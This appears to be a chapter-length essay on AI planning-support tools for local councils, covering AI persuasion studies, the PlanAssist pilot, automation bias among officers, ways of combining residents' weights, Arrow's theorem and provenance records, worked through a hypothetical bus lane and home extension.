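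In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed AI systems to persuade people in text conversations and compared their results with those of members of the public, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The four experiments involved 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved people's opinions on British policy by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When asking people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

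The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. An AI system limited to human length and speed was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

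The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a council usually collects views soon after people have read about a plan, when the effect would be near its strongest, and even a small influence can change a verdict as close as Ben's original one. These results may exaggerate the influence of a tool that isn't trying to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers.

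### One adviser for the whole town

Suppose a hundred advisers each advise an equal share of the residents, and each one's bias moves listeners by 5 points, with equal chances of moving them for or against the lane. Most of the biases cancel out, and the average opinion in the town typically moves by about 5/√100, or half a point. If all the residents instead consult one tool with a 5-point bias, the average moves by the full 5 points. A larger population doesn't reduce this shift, because everyone is exposed to the same bias.

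This would also undermine a council's efforts to defer to residents. If the tool recommends the lane before residents fill in their forms, their weights will partly reflect the tool's values, and the council may mistake the tool's influence for public support. Residents should enter their scores privately before they see any recommendation. They can revise their scores afterwards, and the council should keep both versions. To measure the tool's influence, the council could show the recommendation to a random half of the residents and compare how much each half changes its scores.

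Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying the most persuasive AI systems could sway a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Giving every side access to equally good AI would not remove this influence. A council should be able to replace its supplier, and should test how a new model answers value questions before installing it.

### Four designs for the bus lane

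Tools can differ in how openly they take a position and how much of the question the position covers. The samples below use the earlier forecasts and plausibility scores.

| Design | Sample output |
|---|---|
| Open recommendation | "Create the lane. This gives injuries 0.6 of the total weight, bus journeys 0.2 and trade 0.2. The developer chose these weights. The recommendation reverses if trade gets more than about 0.61." |
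| Fixed constraint | "No score. The plan removes a crossing that a blind resident relies on. Rule 3 excludes any plan that leaves a disabled resident without a safe route. The council adopted this rule and can amend it." |
| Socratic questioning | "You gave trade 0.7 of your weight, and the forecast loss is 2 per cent. How large a loss would make you oppose the lane? Would you change your weights if one of your customers were injured?" |
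| Several ethical views | "Greatest total benefit: create the lane if safety and shorter journeys outweigh lost trade. Priority to the worst-off: first find out who would be worst off on the side streets. No endangering some people for others' convenience: wait until the council has dealt with the 30 per cent risk of more injuries there." |

The open recommendation takes the clearest position, and its weights are easy to challenge. Ben can see that the developer gave trade a weight of 0.2 and ask why. It is also the most likely design to anchor people's own scores, or to become the decision if an official accepts the draft unchanged.

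A fixed constraint suits protections that shouldn't depend on how many people benefit from breaching them. Unlike a minimum that one participant sets, it applies to everyone's verdict, so it needs a source with authority, such as a law or a council resolution. If a developer wrote rule 3 without such a source, the developer would have a veto over every street in the town. The list of constraints should be short and include a way to apply for an exception, because rigid filters give bad answers in unusual cases, as Giubilini and Savulescu accept.

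In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed an AI assistant that would improve people's moral reasoning through Socratic dialogue, asking questions instead of giving verdicts. This gives users practice in judging. The first question, for example, makes Ben consider the size of the loss, as swing weighting does. But questions can also steer people. The second pushes Ben towards the lane, while a question about his staff losing their jobs would push him away from it. The tool should therefore ask Ana and Ben the same published questions, including challenges to both sides. Many participants also don't have time for this kind of dialogue.

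Showing several ethical views makes it clear that the forecasts alone don't settle the matter. Someone still has to choose the views and word them fairly. Schuster and Kilov's definition of a reasonable view could serve as a test for inclusion, but it rests on liberal values, so using it also means taking a position. Views shown side by side can also look equally popular or equally well supported when they aren't.

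Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality in AI is impossible and can only be approximated. Their techniques for approximating it include refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and disclosing a bias in the answer. For a proposed bus lane, refusing is the weakest technique because it leaves the street as it is. Presenting several views works better while people are still deciding what matters, and disclosure is essential if the tool makes a recommendation.

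A council can also use different designs at different stages. Before anyone scores a plan, it could apply the few constraints it has adopted. It could then offer the questions while residents set their weights, and display the ethical views at the public meeting. If it also wants an open recommendation, it should wait until residents and councillors have recorded their verdicts, and keep the text short enough for them to check every claim.

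## Giving a draft assessment to the official who decides

A planning-support tool's recommendation usually goes to an official, who reads it and signs the decision. English councils are testing this arrangement with PlanAssist (formerly Augmented Planning Decisions), which the UK government built with Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty. PlanAssist handles householder applications, which are requests to extend or alter a home, so it would not be used for the bus lane. Suppose instead that Ana, the bus commuter, wants to build a two-storey extension behind her house.

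### What PlanAssist checks, drafts and recommends

PlanAssist first checks that Ana has supplied every document and drawing. It then looks for restrictions on the site, such as an order protecting a tree, compares her proposal with local and national policy, and searches for objections from neighbours. Finally, it drafts a report with citations, which a planning officer can edit. This account comes from OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, a Spanish news report that draws on the government's release of 30 October 2026 and DeepMind's post the next day. According to Larter and Thacker's June 2026 description of the prototype, *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, the draft includes a rationale and proposed conditions.

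The government and the developers describe the handover differently. The housing ministry promised in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG, 2026) that officers would still balance competing considerations and weigh the impact on people's homes. Maltby and Leow wrote for Faculty, in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* (2026), that the tool would recommend accepting an application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. The Telegraph also reported that it would suggest decisions, according to MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026). The picture above GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". It may be an illustration rather than a real screen, but it matches what Faculty described.

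If Ana's extension would darken the kitchen next door, a draft that recommends approval already includes a judgment that the lost light is not a strong enough reason to refuse, though the officer can overrule it.

The required review by a qualified planning officer has mattered more since 31 October, when a national scheme of delegation moved many decisions from councillors to officers. Lester Aldridge's *The New NPPF Has Teeth* (2026) explains that, under the scheme, many other applications go to a committee only if a nominated councillor and a nominated officer agree that they raise significant issues. For an extension like Ana's, the officer who reads the draft will normally be the person who decides.

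The pilot figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. In Barnet, Camden and Dorset, officers reportedly spent 58 per cent less time on assessment and approved more than 70 per cent of the tool's reports unchanged. The summary of Larter and Thacker's October post says the saving was "up to" 58 per cent, but OKdiario notes that the post elsewhere calls this an average, which is a stronger claim. Neither the government nor DeepMind has said how many cases the figures cover, how the time was measured or how many mistakes the tool made, and there is no published independent evaluation. Twelve more councils are joining for a 12-month trial on live applications, and the government wants to offer the tool to every English council by the end of 2027, though no council will have to use it.

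Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) also points out that the saving applies only to the officer's working time. If an officer would have spent five hours on Ana's application, a 58 per cent cut saves just under three hours, but Ana may still wait weeks for a consultee to reply.

### Rule checks and planning judgment

An officer can answer some questions about the extension by looking up a fact or taking a measurement. Others call for planning judgment, the English term for a decision-maker's assessment of how good or bad a development would be and how much that matters. Suppose the council's guidance limits rear extensions to four metres deep.

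| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Are the drawings complete, and do they agree with each other? | Checking the documents |
| Is the house in a conservation area? | A map and the document behind it |
| Is the extension more than four metres deep? | A measurement |
| Would it preserve or enhance the character of the conservation area? | Planning judgment |
| Would it make the neighbours feel unacceptably enclosed? | Planning judgment |
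| Do its benefits justify the light the neighbours would lose? | Planning judgment |

The tool can take this measurement without making a value judgment because the council made one when it chose four metres. The tool can also calculate how far the new wall would be from the neighbours' window, but "unacceptably enclosed" is a judgment about how much enclosure people should have to accept. If the draft contains that judgment and no policy or person supplied it, the tool has made a value judgment.

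Even the rule checks can go wrong. Urbanist Architecture warns that a restriction can exist even when a dataset has no entry for it, and that a tool might assess a window the applicant has since removed from the drawings. The four-metre limit may also need an exception, for instance if the house next door already extends as far.

PlanAssist's developers have considered how to keep the two kinds of question apart. O'Malley's *Here's how the government is using AI to speed up the planning* describes a design that divides the work among many AI agents, each with one small task, such as measuring a single wall. Faculty also planned agents to criticise the others' work, and agents to identify where policy requires human judgment, for example on whether a building is "in keeping with the local character". If one of those agents flags the question of enclosure, the draft can leave it open. If the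 agent misses it, the report will present a value judgment as if it were another completed check.

### Who sets the weights in English law

English courts let the decision-maker decide how much weight to give each relevant consideration. In *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), Tesco had offered to pay for a new road in Witney if it got permission for a superstore there. The Secretary of State gave the offer little weight and approved a rival's site, and the House of Lords upheld the decision. Lord Hoffmann said that whether a consideration is relevant is a question of law, while how much it should count is a matter of planning judgment. As long as planning authorities take every relevant consideration into account and act rationally, they may give each one "whatever weight the planning authority thinks fit or no weight at all".

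National policy can narrow this freedom in advance. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a 2026 High Court case, *Greystoke CB Ltd v Secretary of State for Communities, Housing and Local Government*, about plans for up to 140,000 square metres of business space beside the M40 at Banbury. The planning inspector found that the scheme would cause significant extra congestion, but its effect on the road network would not be "severe". The National Planning Policy Framework (NPPF) then in force allowed traffic to be the reason for refusing permission only if the effect was severe or the scheme made the roads unacceptably dangerous. The inspector nevertheless gave congestion substantial weight, more than any other harm, and dismissed the appeal.

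Mr Justice Coppel held that this was unlawful. Congestion was the main reason for the refusal, and without it the outcome would probably have been different, so the inspector had to address the policy against refusing on that ground. In Mann's terms, the policy had put a ceiling on the weight that congestion below the threshold could carry. According to the commentary, the traffic rule in the new NPPF no longer contains the word "only", so a similar case might now end differently.

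The new framework, which took effect in August 2026, also changes the balance of benefits and harms required for approval. Inside settlements, policy S4 favours approval unless the harms substantially outweigh the benefits. Under part of policy S5, some schemes in the countryside should get permission only in exceptional circumstances, where the benefits substantially outweigh the harms.

Let B be the total weight an officer gives to a scheme's benefits and H the total for its harms. Let k, which is greater than 1, stand for "substantially". Then:

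- **Plain balance:** approve if B > H.
- **S4:** approve unless H > kB.
- **S5, for those countryside schemes:** approve only if B > kH.

The NPPF contains no such numbers and officers don't calculate this way, but the formulas show what the policies do. If k is 1.5, a scheme with benefits of 10 and harms of 12 fails on a plain balance but passes under S4, because its harms are less than 1.5 times its benefits, which is 15. A scheme with benefits of 12 and harms of 10 passes on a plain balance but fails the S5 test, because its benefits are less than 1.5 times its harms, which is 15.

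Early appeals follow this pattern. Lester Aldridge describes a proposed 52-bed care home in Hereford that would harm its neighbours' living conditions. The inspector gave that harm significant weight but still approved the home under S4, because the city needed care beds and the council had identified land for only 3.11 years of housing.

Officers still use judgment to set B and H, decide what "substantially" means and sometimes decide which test applies. Mondaq reports that an inspector at Aston Clinton found that a site very close to the village was not "physically well related" to it, but still allowed up to 66 homes there because the benefits amounted to exceptional circumstances. A tool can therefore identify the right test and set out the evidence without having any basis in policy for the final answer.

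### Why policy differs from a record of opinions

A tool that applies the four-metre limit relies on a recorded human judgment, much as it would if it used a survey. Someone has to explain why the council should act on a survey's result, but the law gives the council a reason to act on adopted policy. Under section 38(6) of the Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004, councils must decide applications in line with the development plan unless relevant considerations indicate otherwise. Councils must also take the NPPF into account, although it isn't an Act of Parliament.

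The people who adopted the policy also meant it to guide future decisions, whereas the 289 online participants who chose between kidney patients were not setting a rule for hospitals. Ana can read the policy before she pays an architect. Opponents know which body to blame and can campaign for a change or go to court. One environmental group has threatened legal action over the new NPPF's biodiversity rules.

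This authority gives the tool a legal "ought", which may still be a bad one. A council could adopt a rule that protects views from expensive houses and ignores light in small flats, and PlanAssist would apply it consistently. The authority can also be disputed. Lester Aldridge reports that councillors in at least four local authorities have refused to change their constitutions for the new delegation scheme because they think it erodes local democracy.

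Past decisions don't have the same standing as policy. MHCLG expects the tool to find relevant "policies and precedent", but Lester Aldridge notes that appeal decisions are not precedents and that each depends on its own facts. The tool should therefore present an approved extension three doors away as a comparison and let the officer decide whether it is similar enough to matter. This matters even more with a model trained on past decisions, because nobody can tell which of them influenced its draft.

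### What "approved unchanged" measures

An officer who signs a draft without editing it may have reached the same view independently, or may have found it easier to go along with the tool. The pilot figure counts both. Let a be the share of drafts that officers would have agreed with if they had judged the application alone, and d the share of the remaining drafts that they let through anyway. If officers leave every draft they agree with unedited, the share approved unchanged is

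u = a + (1 − a) × d.

Officers could leave 70 per cent of drafts unchanged by agreeing with that many and never deferring. They could also agree with only 40 per cent and let half of the rest through, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The other 30 per cent of reports are just as ambiguous, because an officer may have reversed the verdict or only corrected the spelling of a street name.

People defer to human advice too. Bloom (2026), in *Cape Town Planning Tribunal agreed with officials almost every time*, examined 1,328 rulings by a tribunal meant to check the city's planners independently. Its decision matched the planners' recommendation in 1,192 cases, and the minutes recorded no explicit departure in the others. Bloom notes that this doesn't prove the tribunal never disagreed. The tribunal approved two data centres by four votes to one, and the dissenter said afterwards that most members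 didn't know how much water and electricity the application would require. The planners may have been right nearly every time, but the tribunal's agreement doesn't show that they were.

Omissions make the figure even harder to interpret. An officer can look up a misquoted policy, but if the draft never mentions the neighbours' side window, nothing on the page prompts the officer to look for it.

### A blind comparison

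A council can measure the effect of the drafts by hiding some of them. Suppose it takes 1,000 householder applications, has the tool draft an assessment of each, and assigns the applications at random to two groups.

| | Applications | Officer disagrees with the draft | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides without seeing the draft | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Officer reads the draft first | 500 | 20 | 4% |

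Disagreement here means a different verdict or condition, not just different wording. Because applications were assigned to the groups at random, the gap of 6 percentage points is the estimated effect of seeing the draft. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points. With only 100 applications in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, and the council could not rule out that the draft had no effect. If the council had tested only the second group, it would have seen 96 per cent agreement and might have concluded that the tool was almost always right.

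The 6 points may not all be deference. Some officers may have changed their view because the draft cited a tree order they had overlooked, which is the help a council wants. To tell the difference, the council could give some applications to two officers, one with the draft and one without. Where their verdicts differ, a panel of experienced officers would read the full file and both sets of reasons, without knowing which officer had seen the draft. The council could also insert mistakes, such as leaving out the side window, into drafts for closed applications and count how many the officers catch.

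The council also needs to know how often officers disagree with one another without seeing a draft. If they disagree in 8 per cent of cases, a 10 per cent rate of disagreement with the tool is unremarkable, and part of the draft's effect may be to make decisions more consistent. Comparing approval rates with and without the draft also helps. If the rates are the same, the draft is turning about as many approvals into refusals as refusals into approvals. If officers approve 85 per cent of applications without the draft and 90 per cent with it, the draft is making the council more permissive without anyone having voted for that change.

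An effect this large would matter nationally. English authorities decided 33,500 householder applications between January and March 2026, 49 per cent of all their decisions, according to the official statistics in *Planning applications in England*. If every authority had used the tool and the draft had changed the outcome in 6 per cent of those cases, about 2,000 applications would have been decided differently in those three months.

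### How advice changes the weighing

Leaving the recommendation out might not be enough to prevent this. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested what happens when people receive only a prediction. They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Some saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would fail to appear or be arrested, or that a borrower would default.

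The estimates changed both how accurately participants predicted risk and how they weighed it. In the trial setting, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan setting, they became more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. These changes counteracted the potential benefits of better predictions.

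A forecast can therefore change how much weight someone gives to a consideration without containing any value judgment. Suppose PlanAssist reports that the kitchen next door would lose 27 per cent of its daylight, but gives no figure for what the extra room is worth to Ana's family. The officer might give the light more weight because it comes with a number. This is an extrapolation from the participants, who did not have a planning officer's training and legal duties.

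Later experiments suggest that expertise reduces but doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when there are signs that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The same influence on a planning officer judging local character would be much harder to detect, because there is no correct answer to compare the officer's judgment with, as there is for a mammogram.

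*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. One of its three Dutch experiments involved 1,345 civil servants, though it took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. Officials may defer to both sources equally, so the result doesn't show that they resist advice from machines. It suggests that a council should also run the blind comparison on drafts by junior officers, to see whether PlanAssist has more influence than the officer it replaces.

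### Protecting the officer's own judgment

The most direct remedy is to have the officer read the drawings and letters, then record a provisional verdict and the main reason for it before opening the tool's assessment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on AI advice, including one that required a decision first. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a council should expect complaints.

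An independent first look also takes time. Suppose the tool cuts an assessment from five hours to 2.1, and the first look adds 45 minutes. The saving falls from 58 to 43 per cent. If the officer does this for a random fifth of applications, the average saving is still 55 per cent, and the council gets a continuous measure of how often officers change their minds after reading the draft. Officers should also do it whenever an application raises a serious question of judgment. They may become attached to their first answer and ignore a good correction, so the record should include both verdicts.

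The tool could instead provide facts without a verdict. For Ana's extension, it would give the depth, the four-metre limit, the position of the neighbours' windows and the text of each objection, and leave the sections on enclosure and the overall balance empty. This fits the ministry's description of the tool better than a recommendation does. Officers would have to write more of the report themselves, and their decisions might vary more. The choice of facts could still influence them, as Green and Chen's experiment suggests. As a reasonable compromise, the tool could recommend a verdict only when adopted rules settle every question, and the council could check a sample of these cases for judgments that the tool has missed.

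Logging reversals takes less work. According to Larter and Thacker, the prototype already records its own steps. The council should also record when an officer changes a verdict, a condition or the weight given to a harm, along with the reason, and keep these changes separate from wording corrections. But if a reversal requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, officers have an incentive to approve. They should have to give a short reason of their own in both cases, and managers should not treat a low reversal rate as a target.

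Appeals will reveal only some of the remaining mistakes. Ana can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate if the council wrongly refuses her extension, but her neighbours cannot appeal a wrongful approval and can only ask a court to review whether it was lawful. A tool that made officers too willing to approve would therefore produce few appeals. To find wrongful approvals, the council has to give a random sample of approved applications to a second officer who has seen neither the draft nor the first officer's verdict.

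## Combining judgments and recording where each came from

When a council has weights from several people or sources, it must decide which to use and how to combine them. These choices are also value judgments, and they are easy to miss because they look like arithmetic.

Only the weights differ between the rows of the table below. Each argument about the bus lane has the same plausibility in every row: 0.72 for shorter bus journeys, 0.60 for fewer injuries and −0.40 for lost trade.

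| Source of the weights | Route | Bus journeys | Injuries | Trade | Proposal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's form | Deferring | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | **0.436** |
| Ben's form | Deferring | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | **−0.088** |
| Equal weights, set by the developer | Taking a position | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | **0.307** |
| The panel's choices between pairs | Deriving | 0.214 | 0.643 | 0.143 | **0.483** |

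The panel's score suggests stronger support than Ana's, but this depends on how the analyst turned choices into weights. With the square roots of the same strengths, the panel's score is 0.404, which is lower than hers. Even equal weights distort the score when entries overlap. If lost trade and lost shop jobs were separate entries, both at −0.40, the equal-weights score would fall from 0.307 to 0.130.

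Averaging the four scores gives 0.285, but it gives the developer's default the same weight as Ana's considered answer. A tool should therefore report results from different sources separately.

### Ten people and three rules

Suppose ten residents complete the form, seven making the same entries as Ana and three making the same entries as Ben. Three common rules for combining their scores don't all lead to the same verdict.

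| Rule | Result | Verdict on the lane | What it assumes about comparing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.279 | For | A difference of 0.1 means as much on one person's form as on another's |
| Lowest score | −0.088 | Against | The same score means the same level of support on every form |
| Majority | 7 to 3 | For | Zero marks the line between support and opposition on every form |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the assumptions we need to combine measures of different people's welfare. Adding up welfare requires units that are comparable between people, looking at the worst-off person requires comparable levels, and counting the people below a line requires only a shared zero. Combining proposal scores raises the same problem, even though a score is a judgment about what the council ought to do, not a measure of welfare.

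Mann's form gives everyone the same scale and the same total weight. This is a defensible way to give people equal influence, but it doesn't establish that 0.1 means the same to Ana and Ben. A tool can check how much this matters. The mean turns negative only if each point on a shopkeeper's form counts more than about 11.6 times as much as a point on a commuter's, so the verdict doesn't depend on the units being exactly equal.

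A simple majority ignores how much each person has at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that giving people votes in proportion to their stakes produces the greatest total welfare. If the council judged that each shopkeeper had three times as much at stake as each commuter, the lane would lose nine votes to seven. The mean is harder to overturn because Ben's score is close to zero. But someone has to decide what each person's stakes are, and the form doesn't provide that information.

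When there is only one proposal, the lowest-score rule gives every participant a veto. The rule is more useful for comparing versions of a plan. With loading bays added, Ben's score rises to 0.080. If the other two shopkeepers respond in the same way and nobody else's score changes, the mean is 0.329, the lowest score is positive and the vote is ten to nil. The plan would then pass under all three rules, and the council would not have to choose between them.

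Mann advises against using the mean as a decision rule, because the same mean can come from broad agreement or from two opposed groups. Nobody in this group has a score near the mean of 0.279. Mann wants any average to appear with a measure of the scores' spread, and with only ten people, the tool can show every score.

Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the three shopkeepers entered the most extreme scores possible and put all their weight on trade, each would score −1 and the mean would drop to 0.005. The median, or middle score, would stay at 0.436. If people only want the group's score to be as close as possible to their own, they can't gain by exaggerating when the group uses the median. However, the median would also stay at 0.436 if the three shopkeepers had an excellent reason for scoring −1.

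### Combining premises or verdicts

A tool can also combine people's scores for each premise before it calculates a verdict, but this can create an argument that nobody holds. Suppose one resident is certain that the lane will make the street quieter (1) but doesn't know whether the council ought to pursue quiet (0). Another is certain that the council ought to pursue quiet (1) but doesn't know whether the lane will help (0). For each of them, the argument has a plausibility of 0. But if the tool averages their scores first, each premise gets 0.5, and the argument has a plausibility of 0.25 in favour of the lane.

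Yes-or-no votes can produce a similar result, known as the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three councillors agree that they should create the lane only if it would prevent injuries and those injuries matter more than the lost trade. One councillor accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each premise passes by two to one, but two of the three councillors oppose the lane.

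A council that must give public reasons may prefer to vote on the premises, because the decision then follows from reasons that a majority accepted. I think a planning-support tool should calculate each person's verdict before combining them, so that the result reflects positions people actually hold. It can show the scores for each premise separately, for discussion.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

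In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that people sometimes take to mean that groups can't make rational decisions. It concerns procedures that turn individuals' rankings of more than two options into a group ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no such procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
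- It always produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- No one person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between creating the lane and leaving the street alone, because there are only two options. Problems can start when someone adds a third, such as wider pavements. Suppose three equally large groups rank the plans as follows:

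1. Lane, pavements, no change
2. Pavements, no change, lane
3. No change, lane, pavements

Two of the three groups prefer the lane to the pavements, two prefer the pavements to no change, and two prefer no change to the lane. If the council first votes between the lane and the pavements, the lane wins but then loses to no change. If it first votes between the pavements and no change, the pavements win but then lose to the lane. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome.

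Some rules avoid cycles by giving up the last condition. The Borda rule, which the food charity's system used, gives a plan one point for every plan ranked below it. Suppose three people rank the lane first, the pavements second and no change last, while two rank the pavements first, no change second and the lane last. The pavements win with seven points to the lane's six, although three of the five people prefer the lane. If the council removes "no change", which came last, the lane wins by three points to two.

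Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out every way to reach a group decision. Majority votes can't produce a cycle if the plans fall along a line, such as no bus lane, a rush-hour lane and an all-day lane, and everyone likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite. People can also submit grades or scores, which contain more information than rankings. With an odd number of people, ranking plans by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades.

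This works only if the grades mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Precise numbers don't solve the problem. The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers each option isn't enough unless we can also compare people with one another. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the most promising way to escape Arrow's conclusion is to use richer information that allows such comparisons. A tool that combines scores therefore assumes some way of comparing people, and it should state that assumption next to the result.

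The tool can use Ana's own weights to compare trade with injuries on her behalf, but the forms contain no information about how to compare her scores with Ben's.

### Reporting a breakpoint instead of a weight

A tool can avoid choosing a weight by reporting its breakpoint, the value at which the verdict changes. Suppose bus journeys and injuries keep the 3 to 5 ratio that Ana gave them, and trade gets a weight of t. The proposal score is then

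(1 − t) × (3/8 × 0.72 + 5/8 × 0.60) − 0.40t = 0.645 − 1.045t,

which is zero when t is about 0.617. The tool could print:

> "On these forecasts, the lane's score is positive if trade gets less than about 0.617 of the total weight and negative if trade gets more. This assumes that bus journeys and injuries share the remaining weight in a ratio of 3 to 5."

The ratio of 3 to 5 matters very little. If all the remaining weight went to injuries, the breakpoint would be 0.600, and if it all went to bus journeys, it would be 0.643. Anyone who gives trade less than 0.600 should favour the lane, and anyone who gives it more than 0.643 should oppose it, however they divide the rest between buses and injuries. None of the four sets of weights puts trade between these values. The council can therefore spend the meeting on trade and leave the ratio of bus time to injuries unsettled.

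This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which analysts use to allow for errors in their inputs and see which inputs the result depends on. An analyst often starts from a preferred set of weights and varies them. A breakpoint for trade doesn't require a preferred weight for trade, but it still depends on the list of effects and the plausibility scores. If participants scored the claim that the shops will lose trade at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the breakpoint would fall from 0.617 to about 0.502.

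The wording can also steer people. A weight of 0.617 may sound extreme. The tool should add that, at this breakpoint, the trade at risk matters about 1.6 times as much as the shorter journeys and prevented injuries together. Ben may find that easier to judge, and it may not seem extreme to him.

### Mapping several plans

The council can compare breakpoints for several plans. The table uses the earlier plausibility scores and keeps the ratio of bus journeys to injuries at 3 to 5.

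| Plan | Bus journeys | Injuries | Trade | Positive score if trade weighs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.617 |
| Bus lane with loading bays | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 0.801 |
| Wider pavements | −0.70 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.158 |

Some comparisons in this table don't require weights. The lane does at least as well as the pavements on every effect, so no set of weights can put the pavements ahead. For the same reason, the lane with loading bays is never worse than the lane without them. Both conclusions assume that the table includes every effect that matters.

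Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose a more ambitious kind of map for large assessments of environmental policy. Researchers would work with the people affected to describe several "policy pathways", each made up of objectives and the means of achieving them. The researchers would explain each pathway's consequences and disclose disputed value assumptions. Policymakers would then choose a pathway after a public debate.

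The map can also change what people want. In their example, governments want to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and their policies lead to large-scale use of bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise food prices, and clearing land for them could release greenhouse gases. People would then have to add food security to their list of objectives, and they might reweight the objectives or even reconsider the 2°C goal. A breakpoint can't show any of this because it is calculated for a fixed list of objectives.

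In the street example, if the loading bays would take space from the crossing that a blind neighbour uses, the council would have to add safe walking to the table as a criterion. The bays might then no longer be the better choice under every set of weights.

Whoever selects the pathways can bias the map by leaving out an option. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want policymakers and other stakeholders to help choose the pathways, and want the selection to reflect several disputed objectives and values. In the bus lane case, shopkeepers and side-street residents should each be able to add a plan. The map may show that people with different values can support the same plan, as Ana and Ben do once it includes the loading bays.

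The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used this approach to some extent in its 2014 report on reducing emissions, which explored the consequences of different levels of ambition instead of recommending one. This shows that a large organisation can use the approach, but not that it leads to better decisions. Edenhofer and Kowarsch call for further testing and describe the work as immense and time-consuming. A council could map three or four plans for a disputed street, but doing this for every loft conversion would be excessive.

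### Choosing a source for each premise

The council should choose a source for each deontic premise and, separately, for its weight. It can work through these questions in order:

1. **Does a law or adopted policy settle it?** If so, use that policy and cite it. Many policies establish that a goal counts without saying how much, so the weight may still need another source.
2. **Does the disagreement affect the verdict?** Collect a few weights from every affected group and compare them with the breakpoint. If they all fall on the same side, record the range and move on.
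3. **Can the people affected answer?** If the verdict depends on the premise or its weight, ask them and use their own entries. For people who can't answer, such as future residents, appoint a named person to enter scores on their behalf.
4. **Could the council reverse the decision?** Before demolishing a neighbourhood, it should wait for those answers even if that takes a year. For a bus lane that it could remove, it may use a provisional weight and set a date to review it.
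5. **Is there time to ask?** If a reversible decision can't wait, derive the provisional weight from recorded judgments that have passed the tests for using them. If no record passes, the tool should report the breakpoint and a named official should choose.

The tool never supplies a premise on its own authority in this procedure. It may suggest one that nobody has raised, but the premise should enter the evaluation only if a participant or the council adopts it.

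If the tool starts with policy, a bad policy takes precedence over what residents say, so people need to know which policy the tool used and how to challenge it. The question about disagreement can get a wrong answer if the council collects weights only from people who are easy to reach. The council may leave out the shopkeepers, for example, and conclude that everyone agrees.

On this street, most of the work is in setting the weight for trade. Policy might establish that injuries should fall, and the exact ratio of injuries to bus time hardly affects the result. But Ana's and Ben's weights for trade are on opposite sides of the breakpoint, so the council should ask the people affected about that weight.

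### A provenance record

In Mann's procedure, the condensed file already links each argument to everyone who made it. A provenance record does the same for each premise and weight, including those that come from a policy or a model. It needs at least four fields: the premise, its source, the date, and who may contest it. For an imaginary council, the entries might look like this:

| Premise or weight | Source | Date | Who may contest it |
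|---|---|---|---|
| The number of injuries ought to fall | The council's road safety plan, objective 2 | Adopted 14 March 2024 | Any resident can seek a change when the council reviews the plan, or argue now for an exception on this street |
| Bus journeys ought to become shorter | Letters from 42 bus passengers, which the planning office condensed | 2–20 February 2026 | The letter writers can reject the wording, and any participant can give the premise a negative score |
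| The shops ought not to lose trade | Letters from Ben and 17 other shopkeepers | 9–27 February 2026 | The same people, in the same ways |
| Ben's weight for trade: 0.7 | Ben's form, for a forecast loss of up to 2 per cent | 16 April 2026 | Only Ben can change the weight, but anyone can challenge the forecast |
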